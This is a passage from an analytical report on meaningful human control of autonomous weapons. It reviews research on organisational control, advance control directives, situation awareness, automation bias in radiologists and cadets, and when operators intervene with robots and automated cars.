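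Ekelhof concludes, with good reason, that control belongs to the organisation and not to the pilot alone. No single decision settled what happened to the compound, and the most important ones came long before the pilot touched the switch. One person would be unlikely to have the skills of an intelligence analyst, a lawyer, a weapons specialist and a pilot, or the time to use them all during a flight. Dividing the work lets someone with the right skills make each decision, and planning ahead allows more careful analysis than a pilot could manage in the air.

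The argument also applies to people outside the mission. Operators can influence an autonomous weapon only if its designers made that possible, so the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* calls the operator a "latecomer". In the Modern War Institute's *What is meaningful human control anyway*, Trabucco imagines that an autonomous weapon kills six noncombatants and the public asks only whether the operator had control. She thinks people should also ask about the designers and the campaign planner who brought the weapon into the area and authorised it to strike in remote places. An early contributor to the debate, writing for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, takes human control to mean all the structures people create to manage war.

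But an organisation can act only on what its members know, and dividing the work can mean that no one understands all of it. Ekelhof notes that planners develop and approve targets before anyone considers which weapon to use. So the people who approved the compound as a target may know little about the bomb, and the pilot has to trust their judgement that the attack is lawful.

Suppose families take shelter in the compound after it has been approved as a target. An intelligence officer receives a report of this but does not know that the strike is tonight. The pilot knows about the strike but not the families. The lawyer's advice was correct for the compound as it was last week. Everyone has done their own job well, but the attack no longer reflects anyone's informed decision. It may also fail the tracing condition, which requires at least one person to understand both the weapon's likely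 effects and their own responsibility for them.

So the organisation has control only if someone connects its separate decisions and can still call off the strike when one of them goes out of date. In the example, the intelligence officer would only have needed to know the time of the strike and have a way to reach the pilot.

### Patterns for sharing the work

A *team design pattern* is a reusable arrangement of who controls what, and when. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe five for military systems and identify what each requires of the people involved.

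| Pattern | Example | What people need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One person controls the machine in real time | A small reconnaissance drone | Situation awareness |
| A team controls it in real time | The Reaper, a remotely piloted aircraft | A complete picture between them |
| People give precise instructions beforehand | The Harpy | Anticipatory awareness |
| People set a goal beforehand | The drones in *Slaughterbots* | Anticipatory awareness, and an understanding of how the machine turns goals into actions |
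| People and machines work as a team | Soldiers and robots searching a house | Justified trust in one another |

The Reaper's pilot and sensor operator sit together on the ground and talk by radio or other remote link to a mission coordinator and an intelligence analyst. Each person can know only part of the situation as long as the group knows all of it. This is harder than it sounds because someone has to notice when two facts known to different people matter together, as with the families and the strike.

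The patterns further down the table can cope with lost communications, high speed or large numbers of machines, but they are harder to design and test. They also make responsibility harder to assign, because more people may be in control and their control is less direct. The researchers therefore recommend using these patterns only for a compelling reason. In 2025 they considered the last pattern not yet feasible because machines were not good enough teammates.

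Choosing the pattern is part of preparation, and the choice changes which skills to look for in an operator. Someone who flies a small drone well by watching its video may be bad at imagining what it will encounter in two hours.

### Advance control directives

Devitt proposes that commanders write binding instructions, called *advance control directives*, for periods when nobody can intervene. Devitt models these on advance care directives, in which patients state which treatments they would want or refuse if they became unable to decide. A commander's directive would describe the machine, the conditions in which it may operate, and the missions and limits the commander has authorised. It would also state the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, and separate the maker's responsibility from the commander's. Possible uses include robots that search for trapped miners and automatic defences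 against cyberattack. Devitt argues that any autonomous weapon whose use is justified ought to have a directive, but does not endorse any particular weapon.

The commander would prepare the directive in simulation with lawyers, engineers and other specialists. They would slow the simulation down for a system that acts too fast for people to follow, such as a cyber defence, and speed it up for one that does almost nothing for days, such as an underwater vehicle on patrol. The machine would later compare what its sensors detected with the scenarios in the directive and act within the directive's limits.

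One commander would sign the directive and answer for it. Devitt considers making a whole team responsible but rejects this, because acts of war must be clearly traceable to a particular person. Having a single signatory would help with the problem of nobody understanding the whole, since that person would need to know the system closely and would have worked through the scenarios with the specialists. It would help less at higher levels, because Devitt suggests that senior commanders should accept ultimate responsibility for every directive beneath them but expects them to have only a summary understanding of each.

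Devitt acknowledges ample evidence that advance care directives, the medical precedent, have not improved the outcomes that matter, although they have been of some use, such as to patients with dementia. Patients' conditions change quickly, and it is extremely difficult to discuss the possibilities in enough depth beforehand. Devitt replies that people can restrict a machine to a few functions, and that a machine, unlike a patient, will not change its mind. Restricting the machine does make planning easier, but a machine that follows its instructions is no safer if circumstances have changed, and an enemy will try to change them.

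Devitt cites the British attack at Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led to disaster. Soldiers can depart from such a plan when it stops making sense, but a machine can do so only in ways its instructions or design allow. Directives therefore look most promising for short missions in places where little is likely to change.

Writing a directive for a machine calls for different abilities from commanding in battle. Devitt's list includes reasoning about complicated hypothetical situations, reasoning with probabilities, and knowing what the machine can do and what will make it halt. The commander must also be able to convey intentions to it. People can use their own judgement to fill gaps in an order, but a directive has to spell out many more options and the conditions for each. Devitt expects the job to suit someone patient who likes detail and listens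 to specialists. Courage under fire would matter less, because the person writing the directive is not in danger.

The list is plausible, but Devitt offers no evidence that people with these abilities write better directives, and leaves each country to set tests and decide how much training to require. Command experience may only partly prepare someone to write directives. The experienced Marines in the study by Kobus and colleagues did well while reports were still arriving and they could revise their view of the situation, but a person writing a directive has to finish before the reports come in.

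One way to test people who write directives would be to run their directives in a simulation, with surprises they were not told about. Devitt describes a wargame tool that can delay messages and corrupt sensor readings, so that subordinates carry out orders their commander never intended. A directive that worked only when every sensor was accurate would soon fail such a test.

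## Monitoring changing conditions

A plan depends on a forecast, so an operator who can still intervene has to keep comparing the forecast with what actually happens. This requires what psychologists call *situation awareness*. In *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, a set of slides on airline crews, the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley defines it as perceiving the elements of the surroundings, understanding what they mean, and projecting their status in the near future.

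Perception, comprehension and projection are levels, each building on the one before. Someone new to radar who sees a dot change direction but does not realise that the aircraft is turning away has perception without comprehension. A better screen would not help. Projection would mean foreseeing that the aircraft will be out of range within a minute, so nobody needs to fire.

Endsley argued in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995) that attention and working memory limit how much information anyone can take in and interpret. Mental models, which are a learned understanding of how things normally behave, help people cope with those limits. Someone who knows how airliners usually climb away from a particular airport needs only a few readings to recognise a departing airliner, and soon notices if it behaves oddly.

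The slides also report that situation awareness was a major causal factor in 88% of the airline accidents between 1989 and 1992 that involved human error. The figure is old, and because it covers only accidents, it cannot show how often crews lost track of the situation and still landed safely. Hindsight may also inflate it, since it is easy to say after a crash that the crew had missed something.

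### Recognising a situation

In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues studied how fire commanders choose what to do when they have no time to compare options. The commanders usually thought of only one option, and it was usually good enough. The researchers had expected them to narrow the choice to two.

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes the process, which Klein calls a *recognition-primed decision*. A few cues remind the commander of a familiar pattern, which brings a plausible action to mind. The commander imagines carrying it out and, if it seems to work, does it. If it has a flaw, the commander modifies it, and moves on to the next most plausible action only if the modification fails.

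Experts often cannot say which cues they use. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests did, but at first could not explain how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and found a range of cues. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. An operator who cannot justify a correct judgement may therefore still be skilled, so an interview is a doubtful test of monitoring skill.

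The US Navy took an interest in this research after the cruiser USS *Vincennes* mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft and helps the crew to engage them. Kaempf, Miller and Wolf (1993), in *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center*, interviewed 31 experienced Aegis personnel and reconstructed 14 real incidents containing 183 decisions. Of these, 103 were about what was going on. The crews made these decisions by matching what they saw to features they knew, or by building a story that explained it. When they had to choose a course of action, they recognised a suitable one 95% of the time and compared several 5% of the time.

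On this evidence, most of the crew's work is monitoring, because the response tends to follow once they have decided what an aircraft is doing. The experienced Marines in the command-post simulation also spent most of their time on assessment. But Kaempf and colleagues interviewed only experienced people, after the event. Their study shows how such crews decide, or at least how they remember deciding, but not that recognition gives the right answer, since a crew can recognise the wrong pattern just as quickly.

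### When a quick judgement deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman, known for documenting errors of intuition, and Klein, known for documenting its successes, expected to disagree but settled on two conditions for trusting an expert's quick judgement. The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, and the person must have had enough opportunity to learn them through prolonged practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. Firefighting meets both conditions reasonably well, but long-term political forecasting does not, and experts in that field have done no better than untrained newspaper readers.

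Whether weapon operators meet these conditions seems to depend partly on the cues they use. Kahneman and Klein describe warfare, like poker, as both regular and uncertain, because the best moves reliably improve the odds but any one of them can fail. That seems right for cues such as a missile's speed or an aircraft's flight path, but less convincing for cues that an enemy can imitate or hide once they know what the defenders look for.

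Getting feedback in combat is a bigger difficulty. In an exercise, the instructor knows what every dot on the screen was and can tell the trainee within minutes. In combat, an operator who lets a real missile through finds out at once, but one who approves an attack on the wrong building may find out months later or never. An operator who learned only from combat would therefore get much more correction for wrongly holding fire than for wrongly firing.

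Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, but did not wash his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. An armed force that recorded everyone killed in a strike as a fighter would be misled in the same way, since every strike would appear to confirm the choice of target.

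Operators may meet the conditions for one part of a job but not for another, which Kahneman and Klein call *fractionated expertise*. They cite a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau, who found expertise among photo interpreters but poor performance among experienced intelligence analysts. A person reviewing proposed targets may have to do both jobs, first identifying what is in an image and then judging what the people in it intend. Years of success at the first could make the reviewer overconfident about the second, because hunches feel the same whether or not they come from skill.

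Simulators and exercises can probably give operators reliable intuition about how aircraft move and how their own equipment behaves. It is much harder to see how anyone could develop such intuition about strangers' intentions, or about the rare mistakes of a machine that is usually right.

### Fourteen operators and an error message

İşbilir, Çakır and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Multimodal Model of Cognitive Workload Through Synchronous Optical Brain Imaging*, tested 14 professional operators in the cabin of a military land platform, using a training version identical to the real one except that it had no live ammunition. Eight operators had already trained on the platform and counted as experts. The other six were on their first day of practice with it, though all had used comparable platforms. Some of the researchers worked for Roketsan, the platform's manufacturer.

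Each operator wore an eye tracker and a headband that shone infrared light into the front of the brain to measure blood oxygenation, which tends to rise with mental effort. Everyone succeeded in the first task, a routine engagement of a target. The experts took 444 seconds on average and the novices 560, even though the novices could get spoken help. The groups' brain and eye measurements did not differ significantly.

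For the second task, the researchers chose a target slightly out of range without telling the operators. A few minutes after the operator selected it, an obscurely worded error message appeared and the mission stopped. The experimenter waited about a minute, then asked what had caused the error. None of the six novices could explain it, but five of the eight experts (63%) could, although the paper's discussion section gives the figure as all but one of the experts. Even with the lower figure, a difference this large would occur by chance only about 3% of the time if experience made no difference.

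After the message appeared, activity rose on both sides of the prefrontal cortex in the experts but hardly changed in the novices. İşbilir and colleagues suggest that the experts had been working by routine and switched to deliberate attention. Experts who found the cause tended to read the message and then check the screen showing the target, whereas most of the novices looked around the interface for clues. These differences in gaze were not statistically significant.

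A statistical model that combined brain and eye measurements correctly classified ten of the 11 people with complete data (91%) as experts or novices. It was the best of several models the researchers tried, so it would probably do worse on new operators. This is not yet enough evidence to justify using such measurements to certify weapon operators.

The explanations are more informative than the brain scans. All the novices had perceived the message, but some could not even tell that it had ended the mission, so they failed at comprehension. The experts reportedly succeeded because they had met the same problem before. This is much like the recognition Klein describes, and it implies that the experts might also have failed if the fault had been new to everyone. A clearer message might have helped the novices as much as more training would.

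### Does expertise protect against automation bias?

An error message shows that something is wrong, but a wrong recommendation can look exactly like a right one. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, leads operators to act on bad advice (errors of *commission*) and to miss problems because the machine raised no alarm (errors of *omission*).

In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in both novices and experts, and in teams as well as individuals, and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it. They also found complacency, or poor monitoring of a machine while other tasks compete for attention, in both novices and experts, and simple practice did not eliminate it. The bias could still be weaker in experts than in novices.

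Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured the difference in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) by asking 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong. The group sizes below, and the most experienced group's average of over 15 years in the job, come from a Radiological Society of North America press release, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

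| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the inexperienced ones but were still mistaken more than half the time. There were only five very experienced radiologists, so the size of their advantage is uncertain. The figures also compare readings made with right and wrong suggestions, not aided and unaided readings, so the radiologists might have made some of the mistakes without any suggestion.

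When the suggestions were right, experience made almost no difference. An assessor who watched these radiologists on a day when the system made no mistakes would have found all three groups equally good.

### Knowing the task and knowing the machine

Experienced radiologists know mammograms but may know little about AI. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied knowledge of the task and knowledge of AI among 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants practised telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail, then did ten rounds with a time limit of seven or ten seconds. After answering, they usually received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

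When an algorithm advised them, participants with the least background in AI switched to a different answer in 20% of rounds, compared with 25% for those with a middling background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Participants who got every practice round wrong switched on an algorithm's advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores.

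Less switching is not necessarily better. The advice was often right, so someone who never switched would show no automation bias but would also gain nothing from the algorithm. It is more telling that people with perfect practice scores switched more often for an algorithm described as thoroughly tested (about 20%) than for one described as still in testing (16%). People with low scores switched about equally often for both.

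Most participants were also close to guessing. On average, they got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, compared with the 2.5 expected from tossing a coin. Taking advice is sensible for someone who is guessing, so the experiment shows more about how beginners treat a machine than about how skilled operators do.

In a later experiment, reported in *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier sample. In the easier rounds with an algorithm's advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. When only rounds with wrong advice were counted, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjustment for practice scores and other differences.

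Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' military and AI training probably explains the gap, but they did not assign anyone to training. The cadets were mostly male volunteers who took the test in 2025, three years after the public did. They were much better at the task, getting 77% of practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public. Five practice rounds measure skill only roughly, so adjusting for practice scores may not remove the effect of skill. The cadets were also students, not serving operators, and Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that their training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

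Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and the public rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of rounds. These figures probably overstate distrust of the algorithm, because they seem to include people who were already right and had no reason to switch. The cadets' results cover 516 rounds, which is close to the total number of easier rounds in which they would have received an algorithm's advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4 of the 9 experimental conditions ≈ 524).

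### Where the evidence conflicts

Researchers disagree most sharply about whether training helps. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that it cannot prevent automation bias, whereas the cadet experiment suggests that training might reduce the bias. Both could be true, since the cadets still showed the bias, and nobody has established that training caused any reduction.

Researchers also disagree about which way experts err. According to *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), experts tend to rely on AI too little and novices too much, and experienced radiologists are more likely to ignore correct advice, particularly when it contradicts their first diagnosis. The experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study relied on AI too much. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found both errors in an online fact-checking experiment. People gave the AI's predictions too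 little weight, mostly because they overrated their own information, but made less effort when the AI was confident. An expert could well dispute the AI's advice on a hard case and accept it with little checking on one that looks easy.

Researchers also disagree about how much of the bias results from laboratory conditions. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. Evidence of bias was much weaker in studies where experts did something like their real job, and these included all four that found no bias. The mammography experiment is a serious exception because radiologists read mammograms as part of their job, although no patient depended on their answers in the experiment.

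The cadets followed wrong advice far less often than the radiologists seem to have done, possibly because the cadets had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, while the radiologists had the suggestion beside them as they worked. The cadets could also check two or three plain features of an aircraft against a guide, whereas classifying a mammogram depends more on judgement. Consistent with this, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. It cites an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

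Expertise therefore gives partial protection at best. The relevant expertise is the ability to do the task without the machine, perhaps helped by knowing how the machine fails. This ability can fade if the operator stops using it.

### Sharkey's case against quick approval

Noel Sharkey thinks the way people reason rules out some forms of supervision. He chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns for limits on military robots. His *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* borrows Kahneman's distinction between automatic reasoning, which is fast and effortless, and deliberative reasoning, which is slow and needs attention. Automatic reasoning comes first. People can override it by deliberating, but stress or hurry easily disrupts deliberation.

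Sharkey lists four faults of automatic reasoning that matter for choosing targets:

- It suppresses doubt, so an ambiguous object looks like a definite target.
- It invents causes and intentions. Someone watching people load rakes onto a truck may see them loading rifles.
- It favours accepting whatever the computer suggests, which is automation bias.
- It ignores missing evidence. A man firing a rifle looks hostile until the observer glances around and sees the wolf that is hunting his goats.

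Sharkey then ranks five levels of control. At the best level, a person who fully understands the target area deliberates about a specific attack and can quickly call it off. At the second, the computer lists targets and a person chooses among them, which Sharkey accepts only if there is enough time to deliberate. He rejects the other three. In these, the computer picks a target and a person approves it, the computer attacks unless a person vetoes the attack within a short time, or the computer attacks without human involvement. In support, he cites an experiment by Mary Cummings on redirecting Tomahawk missiles in flight, in which operators approving a computer's choice were significantly less accurate when that choice was wrong.

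Sharkey's argument fits the mammography results well, but it fits Klein's firefighters and nurses less well because their quick judgements were often better than anyone else's slow analysis. Recognition also includes some deliberation when the expert imagines carrying out the action. The land platform's operators seem to have switched to deliberate attention when something surprised them. So speed alone doesn't make a judgement bad. Its quality depends on whether the person has learned valid cues, and a mistaken nomination that looks normal will neither provide a cue nor surprise the operator.

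The effect of time pressure is also less settled than Sharkey implies. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathologists' use of AI, describes research as inconclusive on whether time pressure increases automation bias, and suggests that the effect depends on the task. Even so, a reviewer who has no time to look at the evidence cannot check the system's output.

Sharkey's ideal may also be too demanding for one person. The F-16 pilot sent to bomb a compound had to rely on other people's knowledge of the target area. The ideal makes more sense for a whole team, provided that someone is still watching for changes when the attack begins.

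Short of a ban, a reviewer could record a judgement before seeing the machine's, as the cadets did, which at least forces them to look at the case. Dratsch suggests showing how confident the system is, teaching users how it works, and making them feel accountable for the decision. Agarwal and colleagues found that people made less effort when the AI was confident, so showing confidence could backfire. They recommend automating the cases where the AI is confident and giving people the uncertain ones. That may suit fact-checking, but with weapons it would mean that no person reviews the cases where the system is confident and wrong.

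### Two reviewers in numbers

A reviewer's skill can matter a great deal and still be hard to see. In an invented example, a machine nominates 1,000 targets, 950 of them sound and 50 wrong, and two people each review the full set. Each mistakenly rejects 5% of the sound nominations, or 47.5 on average, and approves the other 902.5. The skilled reviewer catches 80% of the wrong nominations and approves 10, while the deferential reviewer catches only 20% and approves 40.

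About 1.1% of the targets the skilled reviewer approves are wrong (10 ÷ 912.5), compared with about 4.2% for the deferential reviewer (40 ÷ 942.5). With no review, 5% would be wrong.

| | Skilled reviewer | Deferential reviewer | No review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong targets approved | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Wrong targets as a share of those approved | 1.1% | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| Share of all 1,000 decisions that were correct | 94.3% | 91.3% | 95.0% |

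The last row shows why overall accuracy is a poor measure of monitoring. Someone who approved everything without looking would score higher than either reviewer, because accuracy counts rejecting a sound nomination and approving a wrong one as equal errors. Approval rates don't help much either, since the skilled reviewer approves 91% of nominations and the deferential one 94%, a difference a commander could easily attribute to temperament.

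The deferential reviewer's 20% is close to what the inexperienced radiologists scored when the suggestion was wrong. If the other reviewer caught only 45.5%, as the very experienced radiologists did, about 2.9% of the approved targets would be wrong. Reading mammograms differs from reviewing military targets, but the comparison suggests that catching 80% is a lot to expect of anyone.

Reviewers may catch a smaller share of a machine's mistakes as it becomes more accurate. If it makes only 5 wrong nominations in 1,000, reviewers see one in every 200 and get little practice at spotting them. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people missed more errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If the skilled reviewer's catch rate fell from 80% to 20%, 4 wrong targets would get through instead of 10. The attacks would be more accurate than before, but the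 reviewer would stop only one wrong target per 1,000 nominations while rejecting about 50 sound ones.

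## Choosing when to act or intervene

An operator who understands what is happening still has to choose when to act. Acting too soon may interrupt a machine that was about to recover, or destroy something that a few more seconds would have shown to be harmless, while acting after the intervention window has closed has no effect.

### A robot in a tunnel

Jiang, Sikka and colleagues studied how people choose when to intervene in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and Monash University. They asked 27 staff and PhD students to supervise a simulated robot on tracks while it explored unknown tunnels, as it might in a search for survivors. The robot drove itself and had to cover as much ground as possible within a time limit. Each person could help it once per run by placing a waypoint on the map for it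 to drive to.

All participants saw the same four recordings, each with a planned failure, so the robot behaved identically until someone intervened. The robot got stuck in a narrow tunnel, at a dead end, or near an obstacle after struggling with a slope, and in one scenario it ignored an unexplored tunnel. The researchers used ten seconds after the robot became stuck as the reference point for a timely intervention. A run ended when the participant placed the waypoint, and the researchers later continued the simulation to see how much ground the robot would have covered.

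The 11 novices, who had little or no experience of robotics or AI, stepped in significantly earlier than the 11 intermediates and the five experienced people. The novices tended to react to obvious signs, such as the robot stopping near a wall. The others gave the robot longer to recover. One intermediate waited 10 to 20 seconds because the robot sometimes solved a problem in that time.

The experienced people also gave better help. Their waypoints directed the robot away from the trouble, while novices and intermediates often directed it the wrong way and, in one scenario, sent it into the narrow tunnel. The robot covered significantly more ground with help from experienced or intermediate people than it did alone, but not with help from novices, some of whose interventions left it worse off.

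Yet the novices rated their confidence in their interventions at 7.0 out of 10 on average, about the same as the experienced participants (6.8) and well above the intermediates (4.2). Only 19 of the 27 participants gave usable ratings. The test statistic that Jiang and colleagues report for this difference (23.3) also doesn't match their averages and spreads, which give about 9, though a difference that large would still be unlikely to arise by chance.

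The robot did best on its own in the scenario with the ignored tunnel. It had no serious difficulty until late in the mission, when it set off down a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a short unexplored one. Only a few people recognised the mistake and corrected it. The rest had presumably already used their one intervention while the robot was doing well.

### How much the experiment can show

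Jiang and colleagues could find only five experienced people, so one unusual person could shift that group's results. They graded expertise after the experiment, from participants' reports of their own background. "Experienced" could mean substantial experience with this simulator or with robotics and AI generally. The groups therefore differ in familiarity, which may not reflect skill.

Allowing only one intervention per run made the runs easier to compare but penalised people for stepping in early. A novice who helped the robot past a minor delay could not help again when it reached the planned failure, though they might have done so if allowed.

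The statistics probably overstate the evidence too. The analysis appears to treat the 108 runs as independent, but they came from only 27 people, and someone who is impatient in one run is likely to be impatient in the other three. The runs therefore provide less evidence than single runs by 108 people would. The comparison with the unaided robot seems to rest on only four unaided runs, one per scenario, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the novices' help was useless.

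People who knew more about robots very likely waited longer. It is less clear whether waiting improved the results, because they also placed better waypoints.

### Experts who learned to wait

The simulator copied robots that CSIRO had entered in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an American competition in underground search. In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) tested the real robots on an outdoor course in Brisbane. In each mission, three or four robots had 30 minutes to find 16 objects, including ropes, helmets and a mannequin representing a survivor. Two operators, each with about 100 earlier missions, ran six pairs of missions between them. In each pair, the operator first directed the robots freely. The robots then explored the same course alone, and the operator could only confirm what they had found.

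The robots found 90 of 96 objects with an operator directing them and 81 without one, though the 81 seems to include two objects reported just after time ran out. Most of the difference came from one pair of missions, in which an added obstacle had made a passage very narrow. In those missions, the robots found 14 objects with an operator's help and seven without it. In three of the other pairs, the scores within the time limit were equal, and in one of those the unaided robots found all 16 objects four minutes sooner.

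An operator was very valuable at one point on one course but made little difference to the score elsewhere. The operators seem to have recognised this. They set priorities, let the robots work autonomously within them most of the time, and drove robots by hand for only about two minutes per mission. After watching the unaided missions, one resolved to "leave them be, unless there's a clear-cut reason" to step in. One also recalled an earlier cave mission in which the operators took over because they did not trust the robots, and rolled them over and damaged them.

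Some reasons for stepping in had little to do with the robots. One operator, in a bad mood after technical trouble, felt more inclined to intervene that day. Stepping in also takes attention away from everything else, since an operator steering one robot with a joystick cannot look after the others. Operators took 103 seconds on average to look at a newly reported object when they were directing the robots, compared with 68 seconds when they were not. Practice may explain part of that gap, because the mission in which they did not direct the robots always came second.

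Waiting to intervene was also risky. During one unaided mission, a walking robot fell after entering a patch of grass. The operator said they would have steered it away, which might have prevented the fall. A score based on objects found or ground covered barely reflects an early intervention that saves a robot.

Robinson and colleagues tested no novices, so their missions cannot show how much the operators' expertise contributed. *I call shotgun!*, an evaluation of a search robot with over 100 novices, suggests that novices can benefit from intervening less. They did best when the robot drove and they gave it only occasional directions.

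### Taking back a car

Drivers have much less time to decide. In conditionally automated driving, the driver may read or watch a film until the car issues a takeover request. The driver's intervention window, which researchers call the *time budget*, runs from the request to the point the automation cannot handle. The *takeover time* is how long the driver takes to begin steering or braking deliberately.

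Liang, Calvert and van Lint reviewed 100 articles on takeovers in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2026). The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds across one collection of 520 results, but the averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Some drivers take much longer than average, so a time budget based on the average would leave many of them without enough time. Liang and colleagues recommend predicting the takeover time for the particular driver and situation, then adding a buffer. In the studies where they could calculate this buffer, the recommended time budgets left an average of 6 seconds after a takeover time of 2.65 seconds.

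The time buffer matters because drivers do not drive well immediately after taking the wheel. Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus (2024), in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, found that drivers in a simulator needed eight to ten seconds to settle their speed and steering. But if the request to take over comes very early, drivers may take it for a false alarm and ignore it.

Some takeover requests leave too little time for any driver to respond. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes road tests in which two cars issued their requests only about half a second before they left the lane. A driver who waited for the request, however skilled, would have had almost no chance of responding in time. Watching the road might have let the driver notice the drift sooner and have more time to act.

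Experience seems to improve how well drivers take over control more than how quickly they do it. *Highly automated driving* (Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues, 2025) reports that in earlier studies experienced drivers consistently took over better than novices but not sooner. The paper's own experiment shows why reacting quickly is not enough. Drivers in a simulator read a text for about six minutes, until the car ahead changed lanes and revealed a stationary vehicle eight seconds away, while two faster cars were approaching in the left-hand lane.

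Of the 113 drivers, 63 avoided a collision and 50 crashed, mostly into the first of the faster cars. Among the successful drivers, 41 stopped or slowed sharply and pulled out only after both cars had passed. The other 22 merged between the two cars. The drivers had eight seconds before reaching the obstacle, but the first fast car entered their blind spot after three. Anyone who had not looked in the mirror by then had to choose when to pull out without knowing about the main danger.

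Drivers who drove more kilometres a year were more likely to succeed, but age and years since passing their driving test did not help predict success. The best statistical model, which combined mileage with tests of memory, coordination and self-control, classified 71% of drivers correctly, compared with 56% if success had been predicted for everyone. Schnebelen and colleagues chose the model from more than 32,000 candidates using data from the same drivers, so it would probably be less accurate for other drivers.

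Experienced drivers may also understand the road sooner, even if they do not reach for the wheel sooner. *Experienced drivers are quicker to achieve situation awareness* (Samuel, Borowsky and colleagues, 2016) compared middle-aged drivers with younger, less experienced ones. Earlier work had found that younger drivers busy with another task needed at least eight seconds to become as aware of the situation as people who had been driving throughout. The middle-aged drivers needed less time, though age and experience are hard to separate here. Training can provide some of the same benefit. In *Enhancing Novice Drivers’ Safety in SAE Level-2 Vehicles*, novices took over better in a simulator if they had practised spotting hazards as well as learning what the car could not do.

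Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues asked eight professional driving assessors to think aloud while supervising an apparently automated car in real traffic jams. One theme in the assessors' comments was taking manual control proactively, whereas the robot operators in Brisbane had learned to wait. Both groups may have been right, because waiting to intervene could let a car hit someone but would only lose some time if a robot got stuck.

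### When a marksman fires

A marksman has to choose the moment of a shot to within a fraction of a second, because nobody can hold a rifle perfectly still. Joan Vickers, who studies how athletes use their eyes, gave the name *quiet eye* to the last steady look at a target before the decisive movement. Expert shooters tend to hold it longer than less skilled ones. The longer look could help them aim, or it could be something good shooters do that doesn't improve their aim.

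The heartbeat also moves the gun slightly. Helin and colleagues reported in 1987 that top shooters fired while the heart was relaxing between beats, but beginners fired at any point in the cycle. Later studies of other rifle shooters did not consistently find that shots between beats scored better, so this habit may matter less than it first appeared.

Marksmen have advantages that weapon supervisors lack. They see where each shot lands, can practise thousands of times, and can usually lower the rifle and start again. Kahneman and Klein would expect reliable intuition to develop under these conditions. A supervisor may never have had to abort a real attack. A marksman's timing is also easier to automate, and some gunsights already time the shot.

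### Accuracy before speed

*Towards Expert-Based Speed-Precision Control in Early Simulator Training for Novice Surgeons* (Dresp-Langley, 2018), a small study, suggests that training operators to be fast from the start can go wrong, even when they will have only a short window in which to act. Trainees watched a camera image while using a forceps-like tool to place a foam cube on five targets. The simulator recorded how long they took and how many pixels of the cube lay off target. Dresp-Langley followed four beginners over at least eight sessions each and compared their last session with the only session of a surgeon who had over 30 years' experience but had never used the simulator.

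| | Average time | Average error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Surgeon, only session | 14.6 seconds | 770 pixels |
| Trainee who strongly favoured speed | 4.8 seconds | 1,146 pixels |
| Trainee who mostly favoured speed | 6.4 seconds | 905 pixels |
| Trainee with no clear strategy | 8.9 seconds | 1,278 pixels |
| Trainee who favoured precision | 9.1 seconds | 406 pixels |

The trainee who put precision first ended up faster than the surgeon and about twice as accurate. The two who put speed first became very fast but never matched the surgeon's accuracy. Dresp-Langley concludes that trainees should work on precision first, because speed comes with practice.

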